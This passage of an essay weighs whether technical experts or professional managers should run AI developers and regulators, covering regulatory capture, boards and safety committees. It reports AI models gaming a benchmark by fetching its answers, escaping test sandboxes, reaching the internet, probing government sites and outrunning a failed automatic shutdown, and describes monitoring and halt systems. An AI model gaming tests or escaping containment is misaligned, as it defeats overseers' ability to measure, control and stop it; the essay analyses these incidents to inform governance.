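All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured c for a real agency head. The model also treats the company's proposal as fixed, which leaves out a benefit of expertise. A company will probably make a better proposal if it expects a knowledgeable regulator to read it. The model also gives the head no power to withhold approval until the company has proved its case. That power would put a generalist in a much stronger position.

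### How AI companies influence policy

Both kinds of capture are possible in AI, and companies already have a great deal of influence over the people who write the rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts came from government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

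In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems officials discuss and how. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Seven mentioned the social or intellectual status of people in the industry. Most experts worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using regulation to shut out competitors.

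Some of this plainly comes from relying on companies for information. The experts complained that companies disclosed little about their training data, and that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are mostly companies with an interest in what the lawmakers decide.

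A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, where outsiders are at as much of a disadvantage as someone disputing the army's own statistics with the army. Officials with more technical knowledge could hold their own in such arguments, but they might also come to treat regulation as purely technical and overlook people who have a stake in it but can't take part in technical arguments.

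The same staffer said that having more technical staff in Congress sometimes made the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. Companies have paid for some of these staff, so critics could call the effect capture. It could equally mean that people who understand AI recognise badly designed rules. An observer can't tell which without deciding whether the rule was a good idea, the same difficulty Kwak had with the banks.

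The interviews also suggest a limit to the comparison with banking. Nobody Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says bank regulators did with bankers. Most didn't think American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, though, and there were hardly any AI regulators at the time who could have come to identify with the industry.

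The "expert from outside the industry" who does best in the model above may be hard to find. One interviewee, who compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, expected many people to move between government and industry, because AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and wouldn't want to work in it after leaving government. Universities may not supply many such leaders. They lack the computing power to study the largest models, so many academics depend on companies for funding or access. At an academic conference on AI ethics, another interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

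Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that AI threatens the incomes of many others, such as lawyers, teachers and health-care providers, who would also try to influence a central regulator. A professional association may be able to mislead a head who doesn't understand the technology as easily as an AI company could. Experts from the labs would be less likely to believe exaggerated claims about what AI can't do, whatever their sympathies on other questions.

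### Between the labs and the government

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles about AI regulation and found 249 instances of tactics that they thought could lead to capture. Ten involved the revolving door, in which people move between AI companies and government. Six of these were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, a public official still held a stake in a company while in office.

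Ten cases are too few to show how common such moves are, especially as six came from 25 articles that the researchers had drawn from their own reading. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Identifying capture tactics also took judgement, and the two people reading each article listed exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their count can't show whether anyone's decisions changed.

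They mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI company. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also brought him up. He had criticised the technology industry while in government, and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral. His case shows that an official's views in office may not predict how he or she will use government contacts afterwards.

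Governments get expertise more directly by hiring from companies. Paul Christiano, who led the testing of advanced models at the US institute, had earlier led safety research at OpenAI. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments have also become nervous about such hires. For example, the appointment of a former Anthropic researcher to lead the US centre was withdrawn. Christiano and Irving were both known for their work on the dangers of AI before they joined government. Like the environmentalists at the Environmental Protection Agency, they may have felt more loyalty to a cause than to a former employer.

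In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills favours giving officials wide powers to read companies' internal documents, interview their staff and delay a release. These powers would make the agency less dependent on companies for information, whoever ran it, since companies could no longer choose what to tell it. But Wills recognises that supervisors may become too deferential, especially where companies can offer much higher salaries. Bank supervisors, the original model for this approach, had such powers before 2008, and Kwak's account is largely about how they used them.

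*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls for conflict-of-interest rules, stable careers, and scholarships in return for public service, so that testing models becomes a profession rather than a route to a job at an AI company. Tabassi saw the problem firsthand as the US institute's first chief technology officer. The paper also points out that companies still decide, release by release, whether to give evaluators access to a model, and that this access comes under non-disclosure agreements.

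Secrecy could affect whether AI testers' incentives resemble those of the SEC lawyers or those of the patent examiners. Any AI company's safety team would admire a government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model, so toughness could be the best way to get hired. But there are only a few possible employers, and one of them made the model. If the finding stays confidential, that company may be the only one that knows how good the tester was.

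## How does overseeing frontier AI differ from running a hospital or a bank?

Hospitals count deaths and banks count bad loans, so a board can see within a few years whether the institution is doing well. Both also belong to large professions, so a chief executive who doubts the staff can ask someone elsewhere. Frontier AI has neither advantage, and it changes much faster. These differences affect how far the research on leaders applies to AI, and they don't all favour the same kind of leader.

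### Tests that are still immature

Chile's hospital reform was fairly easy to judge because everyone agreed that fewer deaths were better and researchers could count them. AI testing has no comparable measure. Nguyen and colleagues, whose lead author was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Tests stop distinguishing the best models once they all get nearly full marks. Results often come without a statement of their uncertainty, and a certificate for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

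If testers ask a model 100 times to carry out one step of a cyberattack and it fails every time, it may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a one in twenty chance of failing 100 times in a row, and an attacker who ran it a thousand times could expect 30 successes. The testers may also have given it poor instructions or too few tools. A leader who sees only "no successes in 100 attempts" has to know enough to ask about both possibilities.

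Models can also spoil a test by recognising it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI was training a model in September 2026 on a task that involved identifying a person from clues in a blog post. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model inferred that the question might come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of search ability. It downloaded the benchmark's questions from its offline copy of the web and looked for the answer in them. If this had worked, a high score would have shown only that the model could find the benchmark's answers. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects testers to replace saturated tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually to write tests that the companies never see.

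All this favours technical experts, especially those who know testing. Goodall's argument that leaders judge work better if they have done it themselves is most convincing where nobody can look up the right answer. The experts' advantage may shrink, though. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's procedures and monitoring it continuously, rather than relying on one model's score on one day. Checking whether a company follows its own procedures is much closer to ordinary auditing, which a good manager understands.

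### Few people to ask

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and these people increasingly work in the private sector. The chief executive of an AI company can therefore get plenty of advice, but nearly all of it comes from employees who trained in similar places, read the same results and often own shares in the company, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

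Chilean hospital chiefs who weren't doctors could work around their lack of medical knowledge because each doctor still decided how to treat his or her own patients. A company can't divide up the decision to release an AI model in the same way, because the same model goes to millions of people at once. One person or a small committee usually decides. Technical knowledge is therefore more useful to a developer's chief executive than medical knowledge is to a hospital chief.

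A shortage of independent experts makes a head who understands the tests more valuable to a public agency, because it can't hire many others who do. But most of the candidates learned the subject at AI companies, which creates a risk of cultural capture.

### How quickly knowledge ages

Leaders in AI can't rely on their early experience for a whole career, as a director of Naval Reactors can. OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in late 2023 and revised it in 2025. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because it was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

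OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates how quickly events can move at an AI developer. Until that summer, the company had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. On 7 August it decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the top level of its risk scale. It announced new safeguards on 18 August, and a model got past them 33 days later.

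The speed of change in AI weakens the case for experts somewhat. Someone who last trained a model in 2020 has no first-hand knowledge of how today's agents behave, while skill at hiring, budgeting and negotiation lasts much longer. But there seems to be no research on how fast a chief executive's technical knowledge goes out of date, and some of it probably stays useful, such as statistics and an understanding of how experiments can mislead the people running them. An expert who still spends time with researchers also has a better chance of keeping up than a manager with no technical background.

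### Harms too rare to learn from

A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, so a clean record is weak evidence of how well a leader is managing the risk. Suppose a company has released 20 models without disaster, and you're unsure whether the risk per release is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 20 safe releases is 82% if the risk is 1%, and 98% if it is 0.1%. If you thought the two equally likely beforehand, you should now think there's a 45% chance that the risk is 1%. The safe releases have barely changed your estimate, although they may well have made the chief executive much more confident.

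Smaller failures are common enough to learn from. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* links to a report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. Airlines study near misses too, but they can compare them with a long record of crashes. Nobody knows how many harmless AI escapes to expect for each disastrous one. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that it wants safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk. But it admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models bring new and complex behaviour.

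The useful background here is the kind of safety management people learn in hazardous industries. Neither a doctorate in machine learning nor an MBA normally teaches it, so neither AI researchers nor professional managers have much of an advantage. Lack of feedback may be worse for experts in one respect, because they are more confident in their judgement and nothing happens to correct it. They could also get used to escapes that do no harm, as NASA got used to damaged O-rings.

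### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The safeguards of 18 August included automatic monitors, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored. For the most serious alerts, the system would page the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the work unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

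On Sunday 20 September, the model that had been looking for the BrowseComp answers found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier under the August rule.

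According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted by IANS, the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The escape was the first the company had reported since it introduced the August safeguards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

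Before starting again, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run. Work resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, summarised by EconoTimes, described the company's new arrangements. Teams of OpenAI's own models now try to break out of the test environments, and a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The most advanced research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable.

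Several of these steps needed technical judgement. Somebody had to recognise that the alert was real, work out how the model had got out, and decide whether closing one gap was enough. The decision to abandon the model was probably the hardest to judge from outside. The training process had correctly penalised the model for what it did, so a sensible manager might have argued that the penalty had corrected its behaviour and that starting again would waste money. OpenAI evidently didn't think the penalty was enough, and judging whether that was right requires knowing a good deal about how models learn.

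The failure to stop the run was a different kind of problem. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the access within a quarter of an hour, but that didn't lead to a halt. A chemical plant safety manager who had never heard of reinforcement learning would probably have asked how long it takes to stop a run, who is allowed to do it on a Sunday, and when they last practised.

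Pausing all the other work mostly required authority. Engineers can stop their own experiment, but only a company's top leaders can halt every other team's work and accept the delay. OpenAI said in August that the earlier security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It has since held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters the same week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

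Sam Altman, who has never worked as an AI researcher, was chief executive throughout. The published accounts mostly describe systems and say little about who argued for what, so we can't tell from them whether a scientist in his job would have acted sooner. But a chief executive of any background could have ordered some of the changes. Under the August rule, staff had to show that an alarm was false before continuing, and a fault in Control Room now stops work too. By contrast, on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the rocket would fail.

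### Who counts as an expert on AI danger?

A board that wanted an expert on AI danger could choose someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain or someone who thinks it almost impossible. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it below 1%. ("P(doom)" is slang for that probability.)

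Field surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some people must have thought both that the risk is overstated and that researchers should still be concerned.

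Many of them knew little about safety research. Some 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

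Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Field tried to test the effect of reading directly by randomly assigning participants a short warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and the changes weren't statistically significant. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, so the test can't show much about the effect of years of study.

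Field's survey also had a response rate of only about one in ten. About 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of these researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Opinions have probably shifted since then. In the survey, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. In July 2026, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities, was probably only a few years off, and that "even the experts disagree" about what happens next.

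Field cites a much larger survey, in which the research group AI Impacts polled thousands of researchers. Roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. That is too many to dismiss as a fringe view, but most put the chance at 10% or lower.

Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with standard technical concepts in machine learning. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, compares AI researchers to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity. So a committee appointing a leader can't infer a candidate's view of the danger from a doctorate in AI, or assume that the people who worry most know the most about how models work. It would learn more by asking candidates what test result would make them stop a release.

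### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Experts who agreed on the facts could still disagree about what to do. Testers can try to estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but the 5% limit in the earlier example came entirely from assuming that releasing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Someone who thinks it does 99 times as much harm should set the limit at 1%. If a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, someone using the 5% limit would release it and someone using the 1% limit would not, and further testing will not settle their disagreement.

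They disagree about how to weigh the people who would benefit from the model against the people it might hurt, many of whom will never have used it. A career in machine learning gives nobody special authority on that. This is the main argument for treating the acceptable level of risk as a public question.

Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that governments hand AI policy to technologists who know little about economics, law or education. His main example is a task force that studied whether the US government should provide researchers with computing power and data. Congress required the task force's twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described the proposed service in detail but devoted only two paragraphs to the problem the service was meant to solve, which was mostly economic. Mittelsteadt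 adds that the cost of computing usually isn't a substantial barrier to newcomers. That is doubtful for the largest models, which universities can't afford to study, but he is right that the report neglected the question.

He concludes that Congress shouldn't require technical leadership and that governments need a wider range of experts. That would probably improve policy, but economists and lawyers have no more right than engineers to decide how much danger other people should live with.

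Hassabis thinks "technologists alone" shouldn't settle the economic and philosophical questions that come after the technical problems are solved, such as how people will find purpose when machines do most of the work. For the dangers of AI, however, he proposes a standards body with leading technical experts on its board. He also calls "cautious optimism" the correct strategy when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. That is a judgement about how much risk to take, and someone who expects few of the benefits could reasonably prefer a more cautious strategy.

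Altman took a stricter line on 23 September, during the pause, when he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Eight days later OpenAI resumed training its most capable models. It has never claimed that its test environments are impossible to breach, so it must have thought the remaining risk of a catastrophe was small enough. OpenAI itself had chosen the conditions for restarting. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and strengthen public institutions that can test models before release.

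Giving the decision to the public wouldn't necessarily make it more cautious. Trump was elected, and he doesn't want to slow down. The decision also affects people outside the country whose voters would make it. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents have carried out cyberattacks that affected government websites in both the United States and Australia. Australians have no vote on American AI policy.

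Defenders of expert leadership can reply that the public can't choose sensibly unless someone understands the facts. A minister may set the limit at 1%, but that limit is little use if nobody in the ministry can tell whether a model's risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%. Mittelsteadt accepts much of this, saying that most government bodies dealing with AI have too little technical capacity and that a government that doesn't understand AI will make bad AI policy.

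Some technical choices are also decisions about risk, though this is easy to miss. Someone has to decide how many times to test a model on a dangerous task before declaring it safe, and whether staff get 30 minutes or five to rule out a false alarm. An official who doesn't understand these choices will probably leave them to the company. That is a good reason to have technical knowledge near the top of an agency, even if elected politicians set the limit on risk.

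None of this helps the case for professional managers much, since a manager hired by a company's board has no more of a public mandate than a scientist would.

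## Who should run an AI developer, and who should sit on its board?

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Fortune (2025), Wang also became the boss of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Wang had never worked as a researcher. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving, and he has since argued publicly that Meta chose the wrong kind of leader.

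### Does the boss have to be a researcher?

*AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which LeCun said that Wang "learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", but had no experience of doing research, or of what would attract a researcher or put one off. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reports that LeCun expected more staff to leave. Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"* quotes him on taking instructions from Wang: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He later called Elon Musk's xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026).

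The evidence for Goodall's argument about credibility and recruitment is mostly about people's immediate bosses, so the argument applies better to Wang, who heads a research division, than to Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta.

LeCun is not a neutral witness. Before Wang arrived, he had reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, who wasn't an AI researcher either. Meta also had a reason to look outside, because its Llama 4 model had disappointed people in 2025 and critics had accused the team of fudging its benchmark results. After that, LeCun himself says, Zuckerberg "basically sidelined" the whole generative AI organisation, which was full of experts. In June 2026 Meta appointed an expert to run its research, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, who is known for her work on security (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). James Webb relied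 on Hugh Dryden at NASA in much the same way.

Researchers also resign from companies that researchers run. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). When LeCun founded his own company after leaving Meta, he became its executive chairman and made Alexandre LeBrun, an engineer who had founded several start-ups, its chief executive. LeCun said he was too disorganised and too old for the job.

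Wang and LeCun also disagree about the danger, and Wang, the manager, is the more worried of the two. Wang, still Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. He also criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). LeCun, whose scientific credentials are far stronger, blames the recent escapes of AI agents on leaky test environments and calls Dario Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). So on this question Wang is closer to Amodei than LeCun is, though LeCun and Amodei are both researchers. Public warnings are easy to make, and Wang's would count for more if Meta changed its plans because of it.

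### What the companies' records show

A fairer test would compare what companies have done. It is easy to check when each company first published a safety framework (a document saying what it will do if a model shows dangerous abilities) and how outsiders have graded the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of independent specialists to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The table uses the December 2025 edition.

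| Company | Person in charge | First safety framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, researcher | September 2023 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, entrepreneur | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, researcher | May 2024 | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk, entrepreneur | 2025 | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, entrepreneur | February 2025 | D |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, engineer and fund manager | None by then | D |

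The two companies led by researchers came first and third. If leaders' backgrounds had nothing to do with the grades, two companies picked at random from these six would do at least that well about 13% of the time (2 of the 15 possible pairs). That is weak evidence, even before considering how else the companies differ. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, also got a D. The two columns aren't independent, because the panel gave credit for having a framework.

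The companies' origins probably explain their scores better than their leaders' training does. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Equally good researchers who shared LeCun's opinions would have built a different company. OpenAI, which is run by an entrepreneur, scored nearly as well as Anthropic and better than Google DeepMind. None of the companies got better than a D on planning for AI that could threaten human survival.

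Stanford researchers also grade companies, but on openness. The scoring is detailed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for its training data and explaining how websites can opt out. In the December 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, and xAI got 14. IBM's business seems to explain its score better than the background of its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who came up through its research laboratories. IBM doesn't train the most capable models, and it sells to cautious corporate customers who want to know where the data came from.

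There are so few AI developers, most of them still run by founders, that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a leader's research background. Founders tend to be overconfident, including researchers who found companies. Boards matter more when a founder is in charge, because the founder is unlikely to be replaced by a better-qualified applicant and someone else has to notice mistakes.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

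OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left.

Four OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was a leading AI researcher. Adam D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer and ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics. Three members with experience in business, investment and politics had left the board earlier that year, and the remaining directors had not replaced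 them.

The directors' complaint was about what Altman told them. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A lack of business or technical expertise doesn't explain the dispute, since D'Angelo had run a company for years and the board included OpenAI's chief scientist. If Toner is right, the directors' expertise was of limited use because they lacked the facts to apply it to.

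The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's removal for the new board, reported in March 2024 that the old board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning employees or investors, and without hearing Altman's reply, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever later said in a legal deposition that the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

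So the directors' backgrounds help explain how badly they carried out the decision much more than why they made it. Any good company lawyer would have told them to collect evidence, line up a successor and speak to Microsoft first. The new board began with D'Angelo and two people who had those skills: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. OpenAI then had no AI researcher on its board until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.

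### When specialists on a board make a difference

English hospitals give some evidence for putting specialists on boards. *Clinicians on the Board* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, 2013) studied hospital trusts between 2006 and 2009 and found that those with a higher proportion of clinicians on the board got better quality ratings from the national regulator. The link was clearest for doctors and weaker for nurses and other health professionals. The researchers also checked whether doctors were joining the boards of hospitals that were already good, and found that this didn't account for the result.

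English rules already gave a doctor and a nurse executive seats on each trust's board, so the study measured the effect of additional clinicians. It doesn't show that a single specialist can change a board's decisions. The nearest equivalent in an AI company is to give the head of safety a seat, which would add technical knowledge to the board, but the chief executive could dismiss the person who has it.

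Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2014) found in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* that financial experts on a company's audit committee, the directors who check its accounts, were associated with less manipulation of the figures only when the committee's members also had high status relative to the company's executives. The researchers treated accounting irregularities and unusual adjustments to profits as signs of manipulation, and measured status by things such as seats on other boards and degrees from elite universities. After a 2002 law pushed American companies to appoint more financial experts, expertise on these committees rose but their relative status fell.

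The finding makes sense because an expert who spots a problem still has to tell a powerful chief executive that the figures are wrong, and keep saying it when the chief executive disagrees. But the finding could also arise because well-run companies attract prestigious directors. It is still consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where Toner and McCauley had a legal right to dismiss Altman but far less standing than he did with staff and investors. Unlike them, an accounting committee can get support from auditors and regulators.

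### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, the committee had four members, including Altman, with Taylor as chair, and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI made it independent, with Kolter as chair and without Altman. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

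Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and his research includes ways to bypass chatbots' safeguards. The other members in 2024 were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They brought a good range of the knowledge needed for release decisions, though none had managed safety in a hazardous industry.

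The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, the former head of model testing at the US institute, joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board, the foundation announced. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asks people to judge the company by results that outsiders can verify.

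That standard is hard to apply to the committee itself. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the highest level on the company's cybersecurity scale. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, so it must have accepted the safeguards. But Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's safety incidents when Christiano joined. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit runs from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. He declined to say whether it had ever held up a release, citing confidentiality.

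A power over releases also does not address much of the danger, because a model can do damage long before anybody proposes to launch it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a test environment, and the one that reached the internet in September was still in training. The Foundation says the committee governs safety practices across the whole company, but delaying a launch is the only specific power that OpenAI described in 2024.

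### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the number of directors they elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change these rules without the trustees' consent.

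The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research organisation; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health charities; Zach Robinson, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement; and Christiano, the only AI researcher. He left in 2024 to work for the US government. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025.

The trustees' main job is to choose people, not to approve models. Choosing people depends less on understanding test results, and leaders of large charities have plenty of practice at it. The trustees still need to recognise a good technical director, which is a milder version of the problem a manager faces in choosing advisers. Their first two choices for the board were Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Both know software and have run large companies,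 but neither had worked on AI safety.

Because a researcher was already in charge, the trustees may reasonably have wanted directors with business experience. But Amodei knows far more than those directors about the models' risks, which makes it difficult for them to disagree with him about safety, the subject the trust exists to protect. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter and Christiano know more than Altman about how models fail, and they have a specific power to delay a release.

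### A fit-and-proper test for AI directors

Bank regulators use a *fit-and-proper test* to check that the people chosen to run or direct a bank are competent and honest enough for the job. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, looks at a candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and at whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs. It presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, and an ordinary outside director after three. People who have less experience can still pass after a closer review, sometimes on condition that they take training.

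In Britain, regulators must approve a bank's chair and chief executive before they start work, and a document sets out what each senior manager is responsible for. The parliamentary commission that condemned the directors of HBOS recommended this system in 2013, because the earlier approvals had done little good.

At the Co-operative Bank, expert deputies did not make up for a chair who knew little about banking. In 2010 the regulator interviewed and approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, as chair. His only banking experience was four years at NatWest as a young man, so the regulator wanted deputy chairs who knew banking to work alongside him. Three years later the bank had a £1.5 billion hole in its capital, and Flowers told a committee of MPs that it had about £3 billion of assets, when the real figure was about £47 billion.

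An AI company in the United States can appoint a director without a regulator's permission. A test for directors could easily copy some of the rules for bank directors. Directors of AI companies should be honest, have enough time for the job and declare their interests, whatever their field.

The experience rule is harder to apply to AI developers. Requiring ten years' experience in AI would favour people who built their careers before ChatGPT existed, and someone might learn nothing about how a test can fail from three years of selling AI products. It would be more useful to assess the board as a group and require at least two directors who can read a safety evaluation without help and say what would change their minds. Two would be better than one because research on audit committees suggests that a lone specialist is easy to outvote. Another director could come from aviation or nuclear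 power, where people know how to investigate near misses.

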